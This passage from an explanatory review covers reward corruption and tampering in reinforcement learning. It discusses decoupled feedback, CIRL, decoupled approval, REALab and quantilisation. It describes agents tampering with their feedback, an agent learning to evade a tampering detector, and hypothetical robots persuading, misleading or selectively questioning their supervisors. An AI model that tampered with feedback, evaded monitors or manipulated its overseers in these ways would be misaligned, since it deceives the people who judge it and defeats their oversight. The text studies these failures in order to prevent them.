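| Stories | Wherever it can hear a story about that state | Yes, if it hears stories in enough places |
| Careful evaluation | In the lab | Yes, if the lab is safe |

An ordinary learner has only one observer per state, which exceeds $2q$ only when $q$ is 0. A CIRL agent does better, but it learns little about rooms at the other end of the house from the human's choice in the kitchen. An agent that learns from stories could still reach a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness, but this does no lasting harm if it hears accurate stories in enough other places. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluation can solve the sensor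 fault problem under fairly realistic assumptions, and that an agent with several sources of evidence is probably the safest. They note that people also learn values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

These verdicts are less certain than the theorem. Everitt and colleagues judged what each scheme would probably allow, without running an experiment or formally modelling any story. The theorem also treats each observation as an exact number that either matches another or doesn't, but a fairy tale provides no number, and a human's action shows only that one option is at least as good as another. $q$ counts the places where the agent's observations are wrong, not the people who supply them, so a single misled supervisor could be the source of every matching report. Everitt and colleagues say that mistaken evaluations and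 irrational behaviour probably need different assumptions.

### Is CIRL immune?

AI safety researchers had been arguing about whether reward corruption affects CIRL. Some held that it doesn't, because a CIRL agent uses its observations only as evidence about the reward and has no incentive to corrupt that evidence. Others replied that the agent observes only the actions the reward leads the human to take, not the reward itself, so it is as vulnerable to corruption as an ordinary learner.

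Everitt and colleagues respond with an example in which a CIRL agent goes wrong. There are two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The agent can go to either one directly, or it can wait and let the human's action make a difference. The human also has two actions, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the first is more likely to lead to $s_1$. In $s_1$, the human's action has no effect on what happens next. In $s_2$, if the agent waits, the chance of moving to $s_1$ is $1-p$ after $h_1$ and $0.5-p$ after $h_2$, Everitt and colleagues specify, where the agent doesn't know $p$. Whenever it waits in $s_2$, it sees the human take $h_2$. It considers two explanations:

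| | Human prefers $s_1$ | Human prefers $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $p$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| What the human does in $s_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
| What the agent sees | $h_2$ | $h_2$ |
| Is $s_2$ corrupt? | Yes | No |
| Chance of moving to $s_1$ | $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ | $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ |

Both explanations predict the same observations, so the agent learns nothing by waiting longer. If it thinks corruption is less likely than no corruption, it concludes that the human prefers $s_2$ and stays there. If the human actually prefers $s_1$, the agent has maximum regret. In the observation graph, all the evidence about both states comes from $s_2$, the corrupt state. With $q = 1$, the theorem would require three observers.

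The example shows that CIRL is not immune to reward corruption, since the agent settles in the wrong state, much as the CR agent did. Everitt and colleagues infer that a highly intelligent CIRL agent might find a state that looks excellent on all the evidence it receives there.

This example doesn't show that CIRL is as vulnerable as ordinary reward learning. A CIRL agent has a second clue to what the human did, namely where the agent ends up, and the example works only because its probabilities make this clue uninformative. If $p$ were 0.4 in the first explanation, the chance of moving to $s_1$ would be 0.6, and the agent could find out which explanation was right by waiting often enough and counting its moves to $s_1$. 0.5 and 0 are the only values of $p$ that make the explanations indistinguishable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the construction is much more involved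 than it would be for an ordinary learner, and that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable. They had to work out the observation graph informally, and they leave open whether a general condition determines when a CIRL agent is safe.

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that the difficulty is knowing the probability of each piece of feedback given the true reward. The agent can't learn this probability from data because it never observes the true reward. Everitt and Hutter had already doubted that designers could specify it, and if designers get it wrong, the agent may exploit the difference between the reward it infers and the true one. Common choices also assume that the probability is the same in every state, which rules out perception failing only in certain states. Kumar and colleagues still expect agents that infer the true reward from feedback to do better than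 plain reward maximisers under many kinds of corruption.

### Asking about an action the agent may not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, including Everitt, Krakovna and Legg, tested a different form of decoupling on neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They replaced reward with *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account. The agent can then be *myopic*, meaning that it picks each action only for the immediate approval.

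This doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. In a toy problem from their paper, one action deserves an approval of 1, and the other deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the agent sees. An agent that asks about the action it is taking sees 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

*Decoupled approval* separates the two. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$, and it uses the answer only to adjust how often it chooses $k$. The observed answer is

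$$\tilde d = \delta(s, k) + c_{s'},$$

where $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's true approval of $k$ in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ is the amount by which the next state $s'$ distorts the score. The distortion depends on $a$, because $a$ determines the next state, but it is independent of $k$. If the agent tampers with probability $t$, it will on average see $1 + 10t$ when it asks about the good action and $10t$ when it asks about tampering. The good action is ahead by 1 for every value of $t$.

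Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for policy gradients, a method that raises the probability of an action in proportion to the score it receives. The expected adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big],$$

where $\pi(k \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing $k$ in state $s$ and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The distortion drops out because it is independent of $k$ and because $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ averages to zero. (The probabilities must always add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others.) On average, therefore, the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from undistorted approval.

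Independent draws were not enough for Q-learning, which stores an estimated score for each action. When the agent's estimates favour tampering, it is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so inflated scores accumulate on the wrong action over a training run. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making smaller adjustments for questions the agent asks often. The corrected version favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs of the toy problem, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none when the agent asked about its own action.

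### The tests in REALab

In REALab, the test environment that Kumar and colleagues built, feedback reaches the agent only through objects in a simulated 3D room, usually a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. Most simulated environments instead have a reward channel that the agent can't touch. Pushing one block changes the feedback for one step, and pushing the other changes it permanently. The blocks stand for anything that carries feedback in the real world, including a person whose opinions the agent can influence.

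In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
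| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The approval agents collected apples until their route took them near a block, and then threw or carried it. Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from myopic approval, because a myopic agent has no reason to look for a block. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. With policy gradients, it reduced tampering to 6%, the same as for the agent trained on true rewards. That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably knocked into them by accident.

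Trying to detect false feedback instead can fail, because the agent may learn to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues used a neural network detector that missed no tampering episodes when they tested it on a separate standard agent. But the agent with the penalty, which was trained against this detector, learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being flagged.

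These results are averages over only two training runs per agent, although the runs mostly differed little. The supervisor was a network already trained on the true rewards, so its approval was reliable, which a person's might not be. A person would also have to judge actions the agent never took and imagine how they would have turned out.

### Two kinds of decoupling

The 2017 definition gives the agent feedback about other *states*, while decoupled approval gives it feedback about other *actions* in its current state. The two protect against different faults. In the 2017 model, at most $q$ states can be corrupt, but they may distort their reports in any way, and the agent finds the truth by comparing reports. With decoupled approval, the agent doesn't compare reports and never learns which feedback was false. Every state may be corrupt, by any amount, as long as the distortion shifts the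 scores of all actions equally.

A sensor stuck at 1 violates this last assumption, since it overwrites the score instead of shifting it. The agent then learns nothing from the answer, but it gains no reason to tamper either, because a question about tampering gets the same 1 as any other. The danger comes from what Uesato and colleagues call a "self-aggrandizing" action, which raises the score specifically for questions about itself. An assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded is good. The user's answers about persuasion would then be too high, and the assistant would learn to persuade. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method would still work if the agent rarely chose such actions, but they have not proved it. REALab could not test this, because moving its blocks shifts a number and can't permanently raise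 the score of one particular action.

More recent work has studied approval rather than decoupling. *MONA* (2025) trains a myopic agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much its action improved its future prospects. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, and it leaves single-step reward hacking to other methods. Similarly, the approval agents in REALab didn't seek out the blocks but did tamper with those within reach. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces one of the MONA experiments and adds a set of experiments with learned approval. There seem to be no tests of decoupled approval itself on the models of 2025 and 2026.

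## What can an agent do when reward is its only evidence?

Stories and careful evaluations take far more work to provide than a reward signal, so many agents will have only rewards to learn from. Such an agent can't find out which rewards are false, but it can limit the damage by settling in a randomly chosen state with a high observed reward instead of the state with the highest one. Everitt and colleagues (2017) prove that this keeps regret low when false rewards are rare and good states are common.

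### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this kind of choice in 2015 and called it *quantilisation*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a *base distribution* over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top 10%, say, of that distribution. In Taylor's example, an agent has to make money on the stock market and may cause a crash, because its utility function doesn't account for crashes. If a human trader would cause a crash one time in 10,000, the quantiliser will cause one at most one time in 1,000, even if every action that causes a crash is in the top 10%. In general, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of drawing from the whole base distribution.

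Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to states. Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one of the states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, each with equal probability, goes there and stays. A house robot would look for many ways to get a high reward and then pick one at random. If the shower is the only place with an inflated reward, the robot will probably end up somewhere else.

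To find a good threshold, take the easy environment from earlier, where the agent can stay anywhere and good states are common. Let there be $|S|$ states, none of them known to be safe and at most $q$ of them corrupt, and let $S^\delta$ be the set of states that pass the threshold. In the worst case, $q$ of these are corrupt and worth 0, and the others are worth exactly $\delta$. Nobody can earn more than 1 per step, so the agent's regret per step is at most

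$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{|S^\delta|}\right).$$

Because good states are common, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all states are worth $\delta$ or more, so $|S^\delta|$ is at least $(1-\delta)|S|$. (This ignores corruption that makes a good state look bad. The bound holds anyway, because each corruption spent on hiding a good state leaves one fewer to inflate a bad one.) Write $x$ for $1-\delta$ and $\rho$ for $q/|S|$, the fraction of corrupt states. The bound becomes

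$$1 - (1-x)\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{x}\right) = x + \frac{\rho}{x} - \rho.$$

The term $x$ is the reward the agent gives up by accepting states worth less than 1, and $\rho/x$ is its greatest chance of landing in a corrupt state. Lowering the threshold increases the one and reduces the other. Their sum is smallest when $x = \sqrt{\rho}$, which means a threshold of $1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$ and a regret per step of at most

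$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

This is the paper's Theorem 23. If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97, and at least 32 states pass it. The agent loses up to 0.03 per step by accepting slightly lower rewards and about another 0.03 through its one-in-32 chance of picking the corrupt state, or about 0.06 in total. If two of 100 states are corrupt, the bound is 0.26 per step, while the reward maximiser and the CR agent could lose 0.99.

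The bound is useless when corruption is common. In the earlier example with states A to D, where half the states could be corrupt, the bound is 0.91, but no agent can lose more than 0.75. Randomising still helps a little. With the recommended threshold of 0.29, the agent picks at random from B, C and D and loses an average of 0.5 per step in the worst of the four worlds, whereas an agent that always settles in the same state loses 0.75 in one of them.

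These figures are averages over a choice that the agent makes only once. In the example with 1,000 states, about one agent in 32 could settle in the corrupt state forever and never discover the corruption. Mancuso and colleagues describe the quantiliser as having sublinear regret, which would mean that its loss per step falls to 0 over time, but the theorem shows only that the loss per step stays below a constant.

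### Why randomising helps

Choosing at random can help when the corrupt state is the one the agent prefers, as in the boat race and the shower. It would achieve nothing if states were corrupted at random. Everitt and colleagues compare random choice with shuffling the input to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that usually takes about $n \log n$ steps to sort $n$ items but about $n^2$ if the items arrive in an unlucky order. Shuffling the items first means that no particular order is reliably bad. Similarly, if an agent always settles in the state that looks best to it, there is a possible world where that state is corrupt and worthless. If it picks at random from 32 states, corrupting any one of them does much less harm on average.

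Standard reinforcement learners also make random choices, but these don't give the same protection. An *$\varepsilon$-greedy* agent usually takes the action it rates highest and takes a random action a small fraction of the time. A *softmax* agent gives every action some probability, with more for those it rates higher. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth 0.99, while 99 other actions lead to a corrupt state that is worth 0 but has an observed reward of 1. Both agents favour the 99 actions, and more randomness doesn't help because even a completely random action leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time. The quantiliser chooses between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it goes to the honest state half the time and loses about 0.5 per step, while the other agents lose nearly 0.99.

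Counting states can also go badly wrong. If a chess program's sensor can be stuck at 1, half of the program's states have a stuck sensor, and all of those pass any threshold. With a working sensor, only won positions pass a high threshold, so the quantiliser will usually choose a state with a stuck sensor. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantiliser would be less likely to wirehead, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions and few policies would include one. But their agent picks from states, and each state counts equally no matter how hard it is to reach.

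### When the agent has to keep moving

A racing boat can't earn its score by sitting on a target, so Everitt and colleagues also define a quantiliser that picks a policy. It picks at random among high-reward policies, which have to get their reward from different states. Otherwise, a single corrupt state might supply the reward for nearly all of them.

The agent calculates how much each state contributes to a policy by multiplying the share of time the policy spends there by the observed reward. Suppose a policy circles through four states, spending a quarter of its time in each, and two of them have a reward of 1. Each of those two contributes 1/4. A set of states *supports* a policy at level $\delta$ if each member contributes at least $\delta$ divided by the number of members, so these two states support the policy at level 1/2. The agent finds supporting sets that don't overlap and that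 together cover as many states as possible. It then picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy that the state's set supports. The agent is more likely to choose a policy with more supporting states because they are unlikely all to be corrupt.

Theorem 28 gives the same bound as before the threshold was optimised, $1 - \delta(1 - q/|S^\delta|)$, where $S^\delta$ now contains all the supporting states. But $\delta$ can't exceed the average observed reward of the available policies. If every policy earns at most 1/2 per step, the bound is at least 1/2 even when no state is corrupt, because it is relative to a hypothetical policy that earns 1 at every step. An agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewards needs a $\delta$ close to 0, so the bound is close to 1.

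The theorem also assumes that each policy settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. A sensor that stays stuck until somebody repairs it violates this assumption, because a policy that leaves the sensor alone gets true rewards forever if the sensor starts out working and false ones forever if it starts out stuck.

Everitt and colleagues offer this agent for theoretical purposes only, since it has to estimate the value of every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With 25 states and five actions, there are about 300 quadrillion of these. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, describes a polynomial-time algorithm for quantilising in a finite decision process, so quantilisation need not be much harder to compute than ordinary optimisation. But the post generalises Taylor's version, not the one with supporting sets, so Theorem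 28 doesn't carry over. Taylor's ordinary quantiliser also does poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. If each choice can make a harmful action 10 times as likely, two choices can make a harmful pair of actions 100 times as likely.

Everitt and colleagues guess that a quantiliser would have to give up only a little score in the boat race. Circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so by giving up about that much, a quantiliser could probably include many winning policies among those it chooses from.

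### The test with 25 tiles

Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler quantiliser on a grid of 25 tiles. One false tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles are worth 0.1. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. They compared the quantiliser with $\varepsilon$-greedy and softmax Q-learning, running each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table shows the average true reward per step. Its last column is calculated from the quantiliser's definition and does not come from the paper.

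| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.8$ | Quantiliser, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the false tile. Extra goals made no difference to it because that tile still had the highest observed reward, but they helped the quantiliser a lot by making it less likely to pick the false tile.

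Only the goals and the false tile have observed rewards above 0.1, so all three thresholds select the same tiles and the choice between them should not have mattered. With $g$ goals, the quantiliser picks a goal with probability $g/(g+1)$, so its expected true reward is $0.9g/(g+1)$. The results with two and four goals are mostly close to this, but all three results with one goal are below it. If the agent worked as defined, an average over 100 runs would typically differ from the expected 0.45 by about 0.045. Chance could therefore explain the result of 0.378, but not those of 0.133 and 0.049. The paper reports that the best threshold varied with the number of goals but doesn't explain why.

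The test doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 23 either, because most of the tiles are worth only 0.1. If the theorem applied, it would limit regret to 0.36 per step for one corrupt state in 25. But with a single goal, a quantiliser that works exactly as defined loses 0.45 compared with an agent that stays on the goal. The experiment shows that Q-learning settles on a false reward and that choosing randomly among high rewards often avoids it, but it is weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

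### Copying the better demonstrations

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) returned to Taylor's version and used human demonstrations as the base distribution. The quantiliser ranks the demonstrations by reward and learns to imitate only the best-scoring fraction. Carey treats true performance as the sum of the measured reward and an unmeasured part, and assumes that the demonstrators lose at most $k$ on the unmeasured part on average. If that part can never be positive, a quantiliser that keeps the top tenth loses at most $10k$ on it.

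This guarantee holds only if the unmeasured part has an upper limit. Without one, the demonstrators might do great harm in the demonstrations with the highest measured reward and make up for it in the rest, which the quantiliser ignores. If the unmeasured part has no lower limit either, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey built three tasks with misleading rewards. In the first, a car has to reach a finish line but earns reward for being further to the right, so a reward maximiser stays on the right-hand hill. In the second, a one-legged robot has to hop forward but earns reward for leaning forward, so it leans until it falls over. In the third, a pinball player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. The quantilisers got higher true performance than the reward maximisers in all three tasks. However, only the hopping robot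 did clearly better than plain imitation, and only when it copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee covered only the pinball task, so it was a poor guide to where quantilisation would help. The results also leave unclear how much of the benefit over reward maximisers came from selecting demonstrations and how much from imitating people at all.

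### Repairing the rewards

Mancuso and colleagues also use only reward as feedback, but they try to find the false rewards instead of reducing the chance of picking one. Besides the detection procedure described earlier, their paper gives a regret bound for cases where the best policy can't avoid the states that the procedure marks as corrupt.

An accurate state $y$ limits what a marked state $x$ can be worth, because their true rewards can't differ by more than the distance $d(x,y)$. The limits are

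$$l(x) = \max_y\,[R(y) - d(x,y)], \qquad u(x) = \min_y\,[R(y) + d(x,y)],$$

where $y$ ranges over the accurate states. In the earlier example of a marked state at a distance of 3 from an accurate state worth 10, the limits are 7 and 13. Now let the agent be optimistic and maximise $u$. The best policy's true reward is at most its total under $u$, which is at most the agent's own total under $u$. The agent's regret is therefore at most the sum of $u(x) - l(x)$ over the states it visits. For an accurate state this difference is 0, so the agent can lose reward only through its visits to corrupt states.

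Mancuso and colleagues concede that this bound is not very useful as a theoretical guarantee, because it is easy to construct cases where the sum is as large as the whole range of possible rewards. They suggest, but did not test, using it to save a supervisor's time. If the agent can ask for the true reward of a state, it should ask about the state whose answer would reduce the bound the most.

Sorting every state is impractical in a large environment, so in the experiments the agent checked one trajectory at a time. This is safe only under the stronger assumption that corrupt states stand out among the states of every trajectory the agent might follow.

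The two approaches can be compared on each other's grids, though neither paper does this. In the simpler grid that Mancuso and colleagues used, two corners worth 6 falsely report 11. If an agent could stay on any tile, a reward maximiser would choose a false tile and get 6 per step. A quantiliser with the best threshold, 9, would pick from six tiles, two of them false, and average about 8.2. An agent that repairs the rewards would find the goal and get 10.

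Repair on the grid from the 2017 paper is much more sensitive to how large a difference the designers allow between neighbouring tiles. A goal worth 0.9 can be next to an empty tile worth 0.1, so they have to allow a difference of 0.8. The false tile differs from an empty neighbour by 0.9, so the procedure finds nothing wrong if they allow 0.9 or more. The quantiliser doesn't require the designers to know how much neighbours can differ, but it needs the goals to outnumber the false tiles.

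Both repair and quantilisation can fail when a chess sensor can be stuck at 1. The false rewards all agree with each other, and a conflict between a false reward and a true one counts equally against both states, so the false rewards may not stand out.

### Later results

Much of the later theory concerns a milder problem, in which only a small share of the rewards are false. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) lets an adversary change a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards an agent receives over time, and gives a version of Q-learning whose error shrinks with experience to order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) constructs two worlds whose observed rewards have the same distribution but whose true values differ by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which shows that some error of this size can't be avoided. This is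 close to the mirror-image argument of 2017, except that each reading is still true with probability $1-\varepsilon$, whereas a corrupt state in a CRMDP gives a false reading on every visit. In one experiment, *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) confines corruption to a region of the state space, but even there it replaces a reward only with probability 0.3.

The idea of not always taking the top-scoring option also applies to language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate $n$ and keep the one a reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that, if the reward model's errors are normally distributed, its overrating of the chosen answer grows without limit as $n$ increases. For a variant designed to protect privacy, the overrating levels off at $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\sigma$ is a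 setting of the method. A larger $\sigma$ reduces the overrating, but the chosen answer then outscores an ordinary one less often on the reward model. Lowering the threshold in quantilisation involves a similar trade-off.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, starts from the 2017 impossibility result and tests what language models do with a single piece of outside evidence. In the test, one of two buttons pays a point, and a reporter says what each press paid. After four rounds, the buttons may swap values, the reporter may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both. If the buttons swap and the reporter stays honest, the reports are the same as if the buttons don't swap and the reporter lies, however long the game lasts. Nik Khah then adds an independent record of what one later round really paid. This record is enough to show whether the reporter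 is lying, and so whether the buttons swapped, because a reporter that starts lying lies in every later round.

The largest model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, identified every lying reporter, but it also called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. It got all of these games right when the prompt also stated that nothing had changed, so it had not misread them. Its accuracy also depended on which round the record covered, which has no bearing on the answer. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters made the same mistake 26% of the time. Both are older models and had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, so newer models that reason may do better. The CR agent of 2017 would not make this mistake, because it draws the correct conclusion from whatever evidence it has. A trained model may fail to identify an honest reporter even when it has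 enough evidence to do so.

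## Which ways of influencing the human teacher do the models leave out?

An agent can influence a person without touching a sensor. The 2017 paper mentions this, but both models represent the supervisor only as a fixed function that gives each state a score.

In the 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter warn only that an agent that learns from what people do or advise could still manipulate its own sensory data to learn an easier goal. The agent could also learn an easier goal by changing the situation in which a person acts. Suppose a house robot thinks its supervisor is equally likely to care about tidiness or not. It believes that someone who cares will vacuum with probability 0.9, and someone who doesn't care will vacuum with probability 0.1. The robot hides the vacuum cleaner, so the supervisor doesn't vacuum, and the robot's probability that they care falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

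Extending the consistency test to human actions, as Everitt and Hutter suggest, would stop the robot from hiding the vacuum cleaner, because the robot predicts that the supervisor will certainly not vacuum, while its beliefs about values imply a probability of 0.5. A better model of the supervisor would also solve the problem, because a robot that understood the effect of the missing vacuum cleaner would learn nothing from hiding it.

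In 2017, Everitt and colleagues listed a supervisor who is "deceived or inappropriately influenced" among the causes of false reward. But they designed their cross-checking assumption for sensor errors, and expected irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations to need different assumptions. For those cases they suggested quantilisation, since a CRMDP does not specify why a reward is false. Quantilisation helps only if false rewards are rare among the high-scoring states.

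Neither paper examines the possible ways of influencing a supervisor one by one. The verdicts in this table and the worked examples behind them follow from the papers' definitions, but the papers don't state them.

| Route | Can the models represent it? | Does a theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the supervisor about the state | The 2017 model can, the 2016 delusion function often can't | In part |
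| Changing what the supervisor wants | Only as false reward | Only if the original wants remain the standard |
| Choosing what to ask | No | No, Theorem 19 assumes random questions |
| Persuading one supervisor who supplies many reports | Yes, as many corrupt states | No |
| Corrupting the feedback permanently | Only with extra states | No |
| False signals about where the agent is | No | No |

### Misleading the supervisor about the state

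The supervisor in the 2016 model scores the complete state $s$, including any dirt hidden under a rug. A real supervisor judges how things look, and so reports $u^*(\sigma(s))$, where $\sigma(s)$ is the state that $s$ appears to be.

Suppose the house robot has time for one job and doesn't know which of three jobs its supervisor wants. It dusts the shelves with a spray that smells of floor polish. The supervisor notices the smell and assumes the robot polished the floor.

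| What the supervisor wants | Robot's probability | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusted shelves | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Polished floor | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Washed windows | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

No delusion function can produce the last column. The true reward is 0 in both the second and third rows, so the function would have to turn 0 into 1 in one row and leave it at 0 in the other. A faulty sensor changes a number no matter whose values produced it, whereas a misled supervisor applies their own values to the wrong state. The 2017 model can represent this case because it gives each candidate world its own corruption function.

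The 2016 theorem still gives some protection, because its proof doesn't use the delusion function. It uses only the match between the rewards the agent predicts and the rewards it thinks the state deserves. A robot that sweeps dirt under the rug expects a high rating that it doesn't think it deserves, so the test forbids the action. But if the robot doesn't realise the supervisor has missed the dirt, the action passes and the robot learns from the mistaken praise.

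Cross-checking works badly here because dirt under the living-room rug affects every report about the living room. The 2017 assumption suits a fault that depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, such as a wet sensor. With the hidden dirt, the supervisor will overrate the living room whether the robot asks in the kitchen, the hall or the lab. A place counts as corrupt if the agent receives even one false report there, so all three are now corrupt and the lab is no longer safe. Ordinary reward feedback is less fragile in this respect, because only the living room counts as corrupt. A quantiliser that chooses among many good rooms would probably end up in a different one.

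### Changing what the supervisor wants

In both models, the true reward function never changes, so they leave out the possibility that the robot changes what its supervisor wants. For example, a robot that is bad at tidying could persuade its supervisor to like clutter, so that the supervisor gives a cluttered house a reward of 1 instead of 0.

If the supervisor's original wants remain the standard, the new rating is false. The 2016 test then works as intended. The robot predicts a rating of 1 but calculates that the clutter doesn't merit it, so the test forbids the robot to persuade the supervisor. But the model treats every change of taste this way. If the supervisor used to dislike jazz and now loves it, their praise when the robot plays jazz also counts as a false reward.

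Designers could instead let the true reward depend on what the supervisor wants at the time. A state can include the supervisor's state of mind, so a utility function can give 1 to a cluttered house if the supervisor likes clutter. But then a robot that plans to persuade the supervisor to like clutter predicts a rating of 1 and believes that the state deserves 1, so persuasion passes the test. If tidying would succeed only 80% of the time, the robot prefers persuasion. This resembles the earlier problem of a utility function that scores the sensor's output, with the supervisor's opinion in place of the sensor.

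So the designers must decide in advance which changes of mind are legitimate, and neither model gives them a way to specify them. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter defined the human's preferences over whole sequences of states. Such a function could give a lower score to a history in which the robot nagged somebody into liking clutter than to one in which they came to like it by themselves. But Everitt and Hutter take this function as given, and someone would still have to work out how it scores histories that involve persuasion.

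### Choosing what to ask

With decoupled feedback, the agent doesn't choose which state it hears about, because the model draws one at random. In a house with ten states, the chance that the robot has heard nothing about a particular state after 50 reports is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The robot therefore can't easily avoid an unwelcome report, although it can still go somewhere that gives no information about that state.

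An agent that wanted to learn would benefit from choosing which states to ask about. It could cover all ten states in ten questions, whereas random reports take about 29 on average. The CR agent would use the choice to learn, since better information helps it maximise the true reward it expects. An agent like Armstrong's, which stays undecided between cakes and deaths because it foresees the answer "cake", would use the choice to avoid asking.

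A selection of answers can mislead even if every answer is true. Suppose the robot has cleaned three rooms out of ten and asks its supervisor to rate only those three. It receives three accurate ratings of 1, so none of its feedback is corrupt in the sense of the 2017 model. A learning component will conclude that the whole house is clean if it treats these ratings as a random sample, but not if it accounts for how the robot chose the rooms.

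The wording of a question can also change the answer. Armstrong gives the example of the trolley problem, in which people judge whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway train. People tend to react differently to diverting the train onto that person with a lever than to pushing the person in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalise from simple examples could ask about whichever version points towards the rule it wants. It could also phrase questions ambiguously, or use a term in a slightly different sense from the person answering.

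A CRMDP does not represent how a question is worded, because a question about a state returns only a number for that state. Designers could treat each wording as a separate state of the agent, and the states with misleading wording would then be corrupt. But a question can be worded in so many ways that a small limit on the number of corrupt states would be hard to justify.

### One supervisor behind many reports

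Theorem 19 requires reports from more than $2q$ places, so five are enough when at most two are corrupt. Suppose the robot wants to know the value of standing in the shower, which is really 0, and asks about it in five rooms:

| What has gone wrong | The five reports | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Bad sensors in two rooms | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One persuaded supervisor answers in every room | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

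In the last row, the robot has persuaded its supervisor that showering is valuable, so all five rooms are corrupt. The robot can't see this and still assumes that at most two are. It therefore takes at least three of its reports to be accurate, and because all five match, it is certain of the wrong answer.

Adding rooms doesn't help if the same supervisor answers in all of them. Persuading that supervisor corrupts all $n$ rooms, and the theorem would then require more than $2n$ rooms.

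More people would help, if they are independent. Suppose three supervisors each answer in the same five rooms, the robot has persuaded at most one of them, and at most two rooms have bad sensors. The robot can first take the majority of each person's five reports, which gives the right answer for the two honest supervisors, and then take the majority of the three people. A single majority vote over all 15 reports could fail, because as few as six might be accurate (two honest supervisors in three good rooms). More generally, $2k+1$ people and $2q+1$ rooms protect against $k$ persuaded people and $q$ bad rooms.

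A limit on $k$ is much harder to justify than a limit on bad sensors. Engineers can test sensors before installing them, and faults don't usually spread from one sensor to another. But a robot that finds an argument that works on one person can try it on others, and people also persuade each other. Stories have a similar weakness, since a hundred of them may repeat one author's mistake. Everitt and colleagues recognise that the way people select stories can introduce systematic bias, but the theorem is based on the number of places where the agent hears a story, not on where the story originated.

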